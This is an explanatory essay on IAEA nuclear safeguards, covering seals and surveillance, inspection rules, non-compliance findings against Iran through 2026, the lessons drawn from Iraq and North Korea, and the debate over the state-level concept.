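A measurement establishes what a can held on the day it was measured. If inspectors then seal the can and find the seal intact a year later, they can keep using the old figure. Inspectors call this unbroken record continuity of knowledge, and containment and surveillance preserve it between inspections. These measures are especially valuable in a store with a few large containers, where sampling saves almost no work.

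Containment is the physical barrier, such as the can, the vault or the lid of a reactor. A seal shows whether anyone has opened it. The simplest seals join a wire or cable to a body with unique markings, which inspectors compare with their records. Others contain a battery and a circuit that monitors a loop of fibre-optic cable and logs each opening. Inspectors also have to examine the container and the way the seal is attached, since someone could cut through the back of the can without breaking the seal.

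Surveillance means watching, in person or with instruments. The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras in 2025, according to Xinhua. It also leaves radiation detectors running in some plants, for example to count bundles of spent fuel as they leave a reactor. With the state's agreement, this equipment can send its data directly to Vienna. Digital authentication helps the IAEA confirm that the data came from its own device.

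If a seal is broken or the camera footage has a gap, inspectors can no longer assume that the contents are unchanged. They have to measure the material again and compare the result with the earlier figure. The break or gap does not prove that anyone took anything, since a forklift may have snapped the seal's wire or a camera may have lost power.

Re-measuring a few cans may take an afternoon. Spent fuel in a welded cask is much harder to reach, so the IAEA normally applies two independent containment or surveillance measures where re-measurement would be difficult. It has also developed a system that compares the operator's declarations with instrument data before the operator welds the cask shut, while inspectors can still look inside.

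Re-measurement establishes only what is present now. If a plant kept running during the gap, its staff may have received, processed and shipped material without inspectors watching. Inspectors would then have to reconstruct those movements largely from the operator's own records. The longer the gap, the more of the account they have to take on trust. This is one reason for concern about Iran, where by June 2026 the IAEA had gone almost a year without access to some declared material (IAEA, 2026).

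### Where inspectors may go

The model agreement provides for three kinds of inspection:

- **Ad hoc inspections** verify a state's first report and any changes since then. Inspectors also use them to check material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived.
- **Routine inspections** make up most of the regular work. Inspectors check the reports against the records, verify the material and look into possible causes of MUF.
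- **Special inspections** follow a report of an unusual event such as a possible loss, or a finding by the IAEA that the information it has is not adequate. They may involve extra visits or access to more places.

In a routine inspection, inspectors may go only to the agreed strategic points and see only the specified records. They can't operate the plant or direct its staff. The state can send someone to accompany them, as long as this does not delay their work. If the state repeatedly refuses to accept inspectors and this impedes inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

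The agreement uses a formula to limit inspection. For plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, the maximum number of person-days a year is 30 × √E, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. For plutonium, an effective kilogram is an ordinary kilogram. A person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector. The fuel plant that shipped 790 kg of plutonium could receive up to about 843 person-days a year. A reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg could receive up to about 2,680, roughly three times as many for ten times as much plutonium. The limit is at least 450 for any plant of this type that handles more than 5 effective kilograms.

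The allowance for a sealed store is 50 person-days, however much it holds, so a state that seals its plutonium in a vault hosts far fewer inspectors. These allowances are upper limits, and the agreement requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum needed.

The IAEA must also keep what inspectors learn confidential. It can't pass information from inspections to other governments, and within the agency only the Board and the staff who need the details may have them. If a drawing of a plant is especially sensitive, the state can keep it in the country and let the IAEA examine it there. The drawback is that a suspicious neighbour can't check the inspectors' figures and has to rely on the IAEA's conclusions.

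These limits make routine inspections fairly impersonal. Distrusting a government gives an inspector no extra right to search its offices, and every inspector has to compare the same kinds of records and measurements. The limits also prevent an inspector who notices something odd outside the agreed points from going to look at it right away. The IAEA would have to consult the state about a special inspection and obtain its agreement to the wider access. If they disagree, the question can go to the Board or to arbitration, and in an urgent case the Board can call on the state to act without delay.

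## What the IAEA concludes and who judges intentions

After a year of inspections at a plant, the IAEA can give the technical conclusion that paragraph 30 of the model agreement requires. For the fuel plant that closed its books 1.5 kg short, the IAEA would report 1.5 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, give or take about 7 kg. The true loss could be zero, but it could also be 8 kg, a full significant quantity, which is just within the margin.

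Governments want to know whether a state is keeping its promise, which they can't learn from a number with a margin of error. So the IAEA's staff, known as the secretariat, combine the results from all of a state's plants with whatever else they know, and report a conclusion for the state once a year. Yukiya Amano, who ran the agency from 2009 to 2019, gave an example of their careful wording in a 2014 speech, *Challenges in Nuclear Verification*. From 2010, his reports stated that Iran was not diverting the material it had declared, but that it was not cooperating enough for the IAEA to conclude that all the nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use. Inspectors can support the statement about declared material with measurements, but they can't measure undeclared material that may or may not exist.

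### When inspectors have no answer

Under paragraph 19, the IAEA's Board of Governors may report a state to the UN Security Council if it judges that inspectors are "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material that should be under safeguards.

The double negative matters because inspectors can be denied access. Suppose guards turn them away from a plutonium store. The inspectors can't report that plutonium is missing, because they haven't counted it. If the Board could act only on proof of diversion, a cheating government would do best to keep inspectors out. Under paragraph 19, refusing them entry can be enough for the Board to act. The Board does not have to show what the government intended, or even that any plutonium has moved.

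According to Carlson, the committee that negotiated the text did this deliberately, because it thought the IAEA was unlikely ever to prove a diversion and wanted the Board to be able to use its powers under the Statute without a definitive finding. The word "may" has since caused some confusion, because it seems to let the Board find a violation and say nothing about it. Carlson reads the word as confirming a power, not as giving the Board that choice.

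Two conditions in paragraph 19 limit when the Board can report a state. Without them, the Board could report almost any state, including Japan every year, because the yearly balance at a large reprocessing plant cannot rule out the loss of 8 kg of plutonium even when none is missing. First, the Board must take account of how much assurance has been provided by the safeguards measures, which at such a plant include cameras, frequent checks and on-site inspectors. Second, it must give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board. Carlson notes that this opportunity protects states against trivial complaints, but that a state that ignores it gives the Board a further reason to act.

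Two neighbouring paragraphs strengthen the Board's position. Under paragraph 18, it can call on a state to take an urgent step, such as opening a building, even while the two sides dispute whether the agreement requires it. Most disputes about an agreement can go to arbitration, but paragraph 22 of the IAEA's model text excludes disputes over a paragraph 19 finding, so a state that thinks the Board is wrong has no tribunal to appeal to under the agreement.

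### Two words without an agreed definition

By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance, yet it had no accepted definition of "non-compliance" or "diversion". Carlson found this surprising, since so much depends on these terms. The word "non-compliance" comes from the Statute and does not appear in INFCIRC/153. Carlson suggested that it should mean a material breach, a violation of something essential to the purpose of the agreement. The most obvious example would be diversion to a weapon.

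Carlson thinks the Board should decide whether a state has diverted material on the balance of probabilities, the usual standard in international fact-finding. After hearing the state's explanation, the Board would need enough evidence to make diversion more likely than not. This is much less than a criminal court would demand, but the Board would still have to weigh the evidence. A 9 kg shortage that the plant manager couldn't explain would not be enough if the plant's measurements were routinely wrong by 20 kg.

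Carlson argues that when a state's refusal to cooperate stops the IAEA from doing its job, the refusal is itself a material breach, so the Board need not decide whether the state has diverted anything. The balance of probabilities then applies to whether the state refused to cooperate. It is usually much easier to establish that a state repeatedly denied inspectors access to plutonium than to establish where the plutonium went.

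States promise to declare all their nuclear material, but failing to do so does not always lead to a finding of non-compliance. The Board examined such failures in South Korea in 2004 and in Egypt between 2005 and 2008, and considered them very serious, but did not find either state non-compliant. According to Carlson, an undeclared activity creates a presumption against the state, which the state can then rebut. The Board looks at how much material there was, how it might fit into a route to a weapon, and whether the state was also doing research useful for weapons. In both countries there were other explanations, including poor training and regulators with too little independence.

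This flexibility has drawbacks. Paragraph 19 lets the Board act without judging motive, but a state that wants to avoid a finding will often have to explain its motives, and the Board will have to decide whether to believe it. When the Board accepts that officials failed to report some uranium because nobody had trained them properly, for example, it is accepting an account of why they did it. Without agreed definitions, outsiders also can't easily tell whether the Board is treating like cases alike or going easier on a state with powerful allies.

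### Who decides what

The secretariat and its inspectors measure, investigate and report. The Board, which consists of 35 governments, decides whether the reported facts amount to non-compliance. The Security Council decides whether they threaten international peace and how to respond, including whether to impose sanctions. The Board can call on a state to correct the non-compliance, cut off the IAEA's technical assistance and seek to suspend the state's membership rights, but it cannot force a government to admit inspectors. Individual governments form their own views of what a rival wants, often from intelligence that the IAEA has never seen.

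Mohamed ElBaradei, Amano's predecessor, explained this division in a Financial Times interview about Iran (2007). He compared the IAEA to a radar screen, which could show him what was happening that day. He said other governments were asking whether they could trust Iran with enrichment in later years, when it might leave the treaty and build a bomb. ElBaradei called that an assessment of "Iran's future intention" and said it went well beyond what verification could do. A decision to go to war over distrust of what Iran might do later was also outside his mandate, and he described himself as "always the adviser; not the decider".

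In practice, the head of an inspectorate evidently makes judgments too, including guesses about motives. In the same interview, ElBaradei said he would have to judge whether Iran was compliant. He also called a new work plan a litmus test of whether Iran seriously intended to resolve the open questions. Asked why Iran was feeding so little uranium into its centrifuges, he said his gut feeling was that the reason was political. The system can still keep such guesses out of the measurements, so that a government that distrusts the Director General can use the figures.

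It cannot keep politics out of the Board, because the members are governments and they vote.

### The finding against Iran

Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That is about 10.6 significant quantities, which is where the often repeated figure of ten bombs comes from. Grossi used the figure in a 2025 interview and added that it did not mean Iran had a nuclear weapon, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). He has also said that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building one.

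This uranium alarmed other governments more than anything else in Iran, but the Board found Iran in breach over something else. Iran had declared the uranium, inspectors had been verifying it, and a comprehensive safeguards agreement sets no limit on enrichment. Grossi told the Board on 9 June 2025 that the agency could not ignore the stockpiling of more than 400 kg of such material (IAEA, 2025). Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons producing it. Inspectors could tell from the accounts how much there was, but not why Iran wanted it.

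The breach concerned much smaller amounts of older material. In 2019 and 2020 inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. After years of questions, the IAEA concluded that these sites had belonged to an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had kept unknown nuclear material, or heavily contaminated equipment, at one of them, Turquzabad, until 2018 before moving it elsewhere. The IAEA also drew up a material balance for experiments at a laboratory where Iran had secretly made uranium metal between 1995 and 2000, and could not account for some of the uranium. It could not tell whether Iran had used that uranium up, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards.

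On 12 June 2025 the Board adopted a resolution on Iran by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions (Murphy, 2025, *IAEA Board Declares Iran in Breach of Non-Proliferation Obligations*). In the text, which the IAEA released the same day, the Board found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material constituted non-compliance. It separately found, under the article of Iran's agreement that matches paragraph 19, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It added that Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was "exclusively peaceful" raised questions for the Security Council.

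The Board did not find that Iran had diverted material to a weapon or meant to build one. The last finding comes closest, since "exclusively peaceful" describes a purpose, but the Board based it on a lack of assurance rather than evidence of a plan. The Board also put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and expressed support for a diplomatic solution.

Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in, although the resolution had not authorised any attack.

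### A stock that nobody has measured

Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since the attacks. It suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law of 2 July 2025 and stopped sending accounting reports on the affected material. It allowed some visits to undamaged facilities. But the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, complained that inspectors had no access to any nuclear facility in the reporting period before the Board's September 2026 meeting. Inspectors went to the Bushehr power reactor later that month.

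Nobody has measured the 60% uranium since the attacks, so nobody can calculate a MUF. News reports usually describe the uranium as "unaccounted for", which is not quite right in the accounting sense. MUF would be zero if all of the uranium is still there, and 440.9 kg, or 10.6 significant quantities, if none of it is. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg remained at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, but it cannot close the balance without measuring what is in the tunnel there. By mid-November 2026 the IAEA had gone 17 months without verifying material that it aims to check every month.

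In a letter of 29 January 2026, which the IAEA (2026) described to the Board in June, the agency warned Iran that without reports and access it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. It drew no conclusion about that material for 2025. The agency could therefore no longer confirm that Iran's declared uranium was accounted for, whereas the doubt before the war had been about uranium that Iran never declared.

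The Board considered Iran's case several times. The June 2026 figures below come from the IAEA resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026). The November 2025 and September 2026 figures come from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* and its later article, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
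|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance but deferred the report to the Security Council | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Called for full compliance and prompt cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Asked Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

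(The Arms Control Association's later article dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026 and attributes it to the loss of access after the bombing. The Board in fact made it a year earlier, the day before the bombing began, and in June 2026 only recalled it.)

The Board thus took almost 15 months to pass on a finding that the Statute obliges it to report. The four Western governments argued in September that the Board had repeatedly given Iran more time and got less cooperation in return. On Carlson's reading, the Board had to report the finding, but the Statute sets no deadline, so the Board could use the timing as a bargaining tool. This may have been sensible diplomacy, but it makes the date of a report to the Security Council better evidence about the negotiations than about the uranium.

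The last time the Board reported Iran, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. On 27 October 2026, Grossi addressed the council and urged Iran to grant access without further delay. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) described the referral as largely symbolic because China and Russia can veto any sanctions.

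### A declared plant with no known location

Iran declared a new enrichment plant, the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day but had to cancel because of the bombing. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA told member states that it did not know exactly where the plant was, what state it was in or whether it held any nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels at Isfahan, which was among the targets of the bombing, although one senior diplomat said its location was still unknown.

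Inspectors can't define a material balance area around a plant without knowing where it is. The IAEA can usefully report only that Iran has told it the plant exists and that nobody from the agency has seen it.

The Board discussed Iran again the following week. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the four Western governments had accused Iran of "stonewalling". They complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge of the enriched uranium for a year and a half. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

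### Iran's objections

Iran has several answers, and they are not equally good.

Iran denies the original breach. It says that it has declared all its nuclear material, that its security services found signs that the uranium particles came from sabotage, and that the IAEA should not rely on intelligence from hostile states. The last complaint resembles the Australian delegate's warning about "information" from a rival. But the IAEA found the particles through its own sampling. The Board objected that Iran had cleaned up the sites and had never given a technically credible explanation of how the uranium got there.

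Iran also blames the loss of access on the countries that bombed it. In February 2026 it told the IAEA that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", according to the agency's report, quoted in PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. The United States and Israel attacked again at the end of that month. In September Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the Board that safe access to the damaged sites was materially impossible.

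This has some merit. Wrecked enrichment plants are dangerous, and the IAEA lost track of the uranium because of a war that Iran did not start. Carlson points to a clause in the model agreement that covers such situations. If a state has good reason to limit access temporarily, such as a major safety problem, it must promptly arrange with the IAEA another way for the agency to do its job. No state had used the clause by 2022. But the Western governments quote Grossi as saying that no technical reason now prevents inspections, and danger at a site does not stop Iran from sending a written report on what it knows about the uranium.

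Iran's better argument is that such a report would have to give the location of whatever uranium survived, which would help anyone choosing targets. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the US president was publicly threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. The IAEA has a duty to keep the information confidential, but Iran may doubt that it would stay secret, and has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government would behave much the same whether it was hiding uranium to protect it from attack or to build a weapon. Iran's silence is therefore weak evidence of what it intends, although it is enough for a finding under paragraph 19.

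Finally, Iran, Russia and China objected in a joint statement that the September referral "lacks a legal basis" and would politicise a technical matter. The legal objection is weak, because the Statute requires the Board to report any non-compliance it finds. The complaint about politics is harder to dismiss, because one of the four governments that proposed the resolution had bombed the plants in question. Russia and China presumably also had reasons beyond their reading of the Statute for voting against the referral. The governments disagreed about who was to blame for the lack of inspections and what to do about it, but nobody on either side claims that inspectors have measured the uranium since June 2025.

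They also disagreed about the programme's purpose, as they had for more than 20 years. Western officials suspect that the old uranium traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that ran until 2003, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful.

If inspectors get back in, they will be able to settle part of this. If they find only 400 kg of the 440.9 kg of 60% uranium, the missing 40.9 kg would be just under one significant quantity, and Iran would have to explain whether the bombs had scattered it or someone had taken it away. If they find all 440.9 kg with the seals intact, nothing will be missing, but other governments will still want to know why Iran made it.

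## Undeclared material and the return of judgment about states

Accountancy can only check material that a state has declared. A government that wants a bomb could leave its declared uranium alone, let inspectors measure it every year, and produce more somewhere else. Iraq did this in the 1980s, and the IAEA did not discover it until after the Gulf War of 1991.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

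Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where it had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. After the war, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq than any safeguards agreement does, and inspectors went into the other buildings on the site. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) lists what Iraqi scientists had been doing in them. The scientists had separated plutonium from uranium they had irradiated without reporting it. They had also enriched uranium by electromagnetic separation, which sorts isotopes by how far a magnet bends their paths, and worked on a neutron source for starting the chain reaction in a bomb. Larger plants for enrichment and weapon making stood elsewhere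 in the country, some of them unfinished.

Iraq broke its agreement when it purified and enriched uranium in secret, but it did not have to report much of the work that led up to this. It properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. Inspectors never saw the more than 100 tons of concentrate Iraq produced from its own ore, because full safeguards begin only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Workshops that made centrifuge parts contained no nuclear material, so Iraq did not have to declare them. Foreign suppliers had no duty to tell the IAEA what equipment they had sold. A state did not have to tell the IAEA about a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so Iraq had no firm obligation to report three large sites still under construction.

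The material accounts did not reveal Iraq's secret program, because it did not require any declared material to go missing. Routine inspections did not help much, since inspectors could go only to agreed strategic points in declared buildings. The IAEA could have asked for a special inspection, but officials had come to see that as confrontational and as requiring compelling evidence. At least one other government suspected the enrichment site at Tarmiya before the war, and several were tracking and blocking Iraq's purchases of centrifuge equipment, but none gave the IAEA the location of a secret plant. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that a tip about Tarmiya would have been enough for the agency to act on.

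The IAEA first used swipe sampling in Iraq after the war, a technique that intelligence services had previously not shared. Inspectors wipe a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory looks for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium and measures the isotopes in each one. Enrichment plants are hard to keep perfectly clean, so a particle of enriched uranium in a building that supposedly never held any is good evidence that somebody enriched uranium nearby or brought it there, but it does not show how much uranium was involved.

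### North Korea's declaration

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. Its first declaration listed a reactor at Yongbyon and a "radiochemical laboratory" that was actually a large reprocessing plant. North Korea told the IAEA that it had processed a few dozen damaged fuel elements there in a single run and separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, about an eightieth of a significant quantity. If inspectors had done no more than weigh that plutonium and compare it with the declaration, they might have found nothing wrong.

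Inspectors also took samples of the plutonium and wiped the glove boxes where North Korean staff had handled it. Chemists can estimate how long ago plutonium was separated, because one of its isotopes slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. Plutonium from a single run should therefore appear to be the same age. The laboratory results pointed to several runs, so North Korea's account could not be right.

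The samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made, but its radioactive waste might have. The United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures near the plant that seemed to be disguised waste stores. When the agency showed the images to the Board, the members were "stunned to silence", according to Rosenthal and colleagues. In 1970, the committee that wrote the model agreement had dismissed the idea of using information from rival governments.

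North Korea said the structures were military and refused access. The IAEA's Director General, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, and the Board demanded that North Korea allow it within three months. North Korea refused again and threatened to leave the NPT. The Board then reported North Korea to the Security Council, which could not make it comply either. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze the plants at Yongbyon under IAEA supervision, but inspectors were still not able to sample the waste. The inspectors had established that the declaration was false without guessing at anyone's motives, but they could not say how many kilograms it left out.

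Verification went better in South Africa, mainly because the government cooperated. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 after running enrichment plants outside safeguards for years, and it did not mention a weapons programme in its first report to the IAEA. Inspectors found discrepancies in the inventory and asked about two suspicious sites. One was a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. In 1993 South Africa disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons, and invited the IAEA to check. Inspectors could then visit any relevant location and interview the people who had run the programme.

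### From correct to complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything in it is accounted for, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Iraq's was correct enough to pass inspection but far from complete. Between 1991 and 1993 the IAEA's member governments decided in a series of steps that the agency should check completeness too. In September 1991 they asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was both correct and complete. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed the IAEA's right to ensure that all nuclear material in peaceful activities was under safeguards, and confirmed that special inspections were one way to do this. In February 1993 the Board called it "essential" to assess the completeness of North Korea's first report.

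The Board also changed the rule that had let Iraq leave unfinished plants undeclared. From 1992, the IAEA asked states to provide design information much earlier than the previous deadline of 180 days before a plant received nuclear material.

At the end of 1993 the secretariat began a larger review, Programme 93+2. It sorted the possible improvements into those the IAEA could make under existing agreements and those for which it wanted new legal authority. The first group included environmental sampling, the collection of swipes and similar samples. In 1995 the Board accepted that inspectors could take these samples anywhere they already had access. The IAEA, which had mostly assessed one facility at a time, also began to evaluate what it knew about a country as a whole.

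The measures that needed new authority became the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that the Board approved in May 1997. A state that accepts it must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its fuel cycle research even where it involves no nuclear material, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its production and exports of certain specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. Inspectors can go to any building on a nuclear site. They can also ask to visit other places in the country to resolve a question or an inconsistency. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access.

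Most of these provisions would have helped in Iraq. Inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha, and Iraq would have had to declare its ore production and its centrifuge workshops. A determined government could still have lied about them, but it would have needed to keep many more declarations consistent with one another. The negotiators made compromises to limit the cost to industry. The IAEA had proposed that states report both imports and exports of equipment, so that it could compare the two, but the protocol requires routine reports only of exports. It also does not require states to report ordinary industrial equipment that could be used in a nuclear programme.

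### Two conclusions about a state

Since 1999 the IAEA has been able to conclude either that a country's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities or that all of its nuclear material did, provided the country has a comprehensive agreement. The IAEA calls the second of these the broader conclusion. To reach it, the IAEA must have looked for signs of undeclared material or activities and found none, and the country must have an additional protocol in force.

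NEI Magazine gives the full breakdown for 2024 for the 182 states with comprehensive agreements:

| What the IAEA concluded for 2024 | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities (additional protocol in force) | 61 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful activities (no additional protocol) | 31 |
| No conclusion, because the state had an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 |

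For 2025 the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states, according to the EU, and was still evaluating another 63 that had an additional protocol.

A state can lack the broader conclusion without having done anything suspicious. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine for 2025 because conditions outside Ukraine's control prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material. The agency found nothing there that raised a proliferation concern. Many other states are still waiting for the IAEA to finish evaluating them.

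Governments nevertheless treat the broader conclusion as official confirmation of good conduct. When the United Arab Emirates received it for a fourth consecutive year, Rasheed (2026), in *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?*, described it as the highest level of assurance that the IAEA provides and a sign of the country's commitment to non-proliferation. This reading is understandable, but the IAEA's finding is about nuclear material, so a government that plans to build weapons but has not yet started would qualify as well as an honest one.

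The conclusion about a whole country also affects how often inspectors count the material in a single reactor, because it lets the IAEA relax some of its deadlines. If the agency is satisfied that the country has no secret reprocessing plant, it can cut its inspections of an ordinary power reactor from four a year to one. It calls this integrated safeguards.

### How the IAEA plans safeguards for a whole state

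The state-level concept is the practice of planning and evaluating safeguards for a state as a whole. It replaced a more mechanical approach based on the Safeguards Criteria, which listed inspectors' activities but not what each was supposed to detect, so inspectors concentrated on completing the list.

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) is the most detailed public account of the newer method. For every state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA starts from the same three objectives, which are to detect any diversion of declared material, any undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and any undeclared material or activities elsewhere in the country.

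Analysts then work out how that state could get material for a bomb, a process called acquisition path analysis. Suppose a country has declared a small research reactor and a plant that processes natural uranium. One possible route would be to take uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the declared reactor, and separate the plutonium at another secret site. Detecting each step becomes a technical objective. A state with an enrichment plant would have other routes, and one with no nuclear facilities would have to begin by building or buying something.

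The analysts look for routes that are plausible given the state's material, plants and technical skills, without asking whether its government wants to follow any of them. They consider steps that produce or process nuclear material, but not the other work needed to build a weapon.

Next, the IAEA ranks the objectives and chooses measures for each. It gives priority to steps that are close to weapon-usable material, that the state is technically able to take, or that several routes share. To detect spent fuel missing from a declared reactor, the IAEA can use accountancy and inspections. To detect reprocessing in a declared laboratory, inspectors check that the building still matches its declared design. To detect work at a secret site, the IAEA relies mostly on open sources and, where the state has an additional protocol, complementary access. Where possible, analysts identify more than one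 measure for each objective so they can compare costs.

The IAEA adjusts these plans using six "state-specific factors", and it describes the list as exhaustive:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state
- the state's nuclear industry and related technical abilities
- the technical quality of its national accounting system
- whether the IAEA can use measures such as unannounced inspections and remote monitoring there
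- how well the state and the IAEA cooperate, including whether reports arrive on time and inspectors get visas
- the IAEA's experience in the state, from unreliable electricity to unresolved anomalies

The result is a plan for the year's inspections and headquarters work. A separate group of staff for each state prepares the annual conclusion by reviewing inspection results, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments, and following up any inconsistencies.

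By 2014 the method had changed fieldwork less than its critics feared. Only 53 states had a tailored plan, and all of them already had the broader conclusion. For other states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA said activities based on the old criteria would remain the main way to check declared facilities. Work at headquarters has since become substantial. In 2025 the IAEA acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to Xinhua, nearly as many as the verifications it carried out in the field.

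### The dispute of 2012 to 2014

Russia openly challenged the state-level concept in 2012, and other states shared some of its concerns. At that year's General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, they warned that the agency might make political and subjective judgments about states. They asked what counted as relevant information and why the secretariat could introduce the concept without approval from the Board or the Conference. Some suggested that officials were making decisions "behind closed doors".

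The secretariat first answered its critics in August 2013 with an 11-page report, which did not satisfy them. It then held six technical meetings with member states and issued the supplementary document a year later. In it, the secretariat argued that the six factors were factual and excluded political considerations, that staff would apply the same procedures to every state with the same type of agreement, and that committees would review each new plan. It also promised that the concept would create no new obligations for states and that accountancy would remain at the core of safeguards. It said the aim was not to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

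Some of these assurances are easier to check than others. An outsider can confirm that a state has an enrichment plant or an additional protocol. But the plan for each state is an internal document, so other governments cannot see how the IAEA weighed late reports against unresolved anomalies. Even under uniform procedures, the IAEA may inspect one state once a year and another with identical reactors four times, because it has reached different conclusions about the rest of their territory.

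Laura Rockwood, who worked on safeguards law at the IAEA from 1985 until she retired as a section head in 2013, defended the state-level concept in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, published by the Arms Control Association. She argued that it was another name for an established practice. The IAEA had evaluated states as a whole since the 1990s, had told the Board about integrated safeguards in 2002, and had used the term "state-level concept" in a report to the Board in 2005, and nobody had seriously objected. She accepted that states needed more explanation than the secretariat had first given them, and that a perceived lack of transparency had fed their distrust.

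This answers the charge that the secretariat had invented something in secret. It answers the worry about subjective judgment less well, because an old practice can still be subjective. The secretariat had also planned to extend tailored approaches from states that already had the broader conclusion to all other states. Tailored approaches had usually meant fewer inspections for the first group, so those states had little reason to complain. A state about which the IAEA still had questions could not expect the same reduction.

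### How far the mandate reaches

Rockwood was more worried about a legal claim that some states had revived during the dispute. They argued that a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone gives the IAEA authority only over declared material, and that its authority to look for undeclared material comes from the Additional Protocol. If they were right, a state could avoid that scrutiny by not accepting the protocol.

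Rockwood relied first on the text of INFCIRC/153, under which the IAEA has "the right and the obligation" to ensure that safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful activities. She noted that the committee had rejected a proposal to confine inspectors to material the state had reported. She also relied on the decisions of 1991 to 1993, all made before the Additional Protocol.

Pierre-Emmanuel Dupont made the opposing case in Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran*, using the records of a March 1995 Board meeting. The Director General had asked the Board to confirm that comprehensive agreements were meant to verify both correctness and completeness. Brazil's governor replied that this would be "a new concept", not a confirmation. She had studied the records of the 1970 committee and found nothing to support it, and she said the earlier decisions concerned the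 first inventories of two particular countries. Cuba, Mexico, India, China and others also had reservations. Russia did too, so its 2012 challenge was less of a departure than Rockwood suggested when she wrote that it had supported all the early efforts to strengthen safeguards. Dupont concluded that the Board had never reached an agreement that would settle how to interpret the text.

Rockwood answered that all comprehensive agreements are the same in substance, so a ruling about South Africa or North Korea applies to the rest. Rockwood added that the Board often makes decisions through a chairman's summary, even on non-compliance. Dupont is probably right that governments did not all agree in 1995. But that disagreement matters most if the original text is unclear, and the word "all" is hard to read as "all declared".

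Another critic, the legal scholar Dan Joyner, cited a passage from the second volume of the history by Rosenthal and colleagues in Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014). The passage suggests that the protocol's existence implies, politically if not also legally, that the IAEA lacked some authority without it, but it is about whether the IAEA may use the protocol's measures in states that have not accepted it. Rockwood agreed that a comprehensive agreement offers only limited tools. Rosenthal and colleagues write in their first volume that INFCIRC/153 makes clear the IAEA's duty to cover all material. So the critics have a good argument about what inspectors may demand without a protocol, but a much weaker one about what the IAEA is supposed to verify.

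Some critics accepted that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared material but denied that it may look for them. Rockwood replied that an agency that does not look is unlikely to find any. She quoted Blix, who in 1995 compared this approach to searching for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there.

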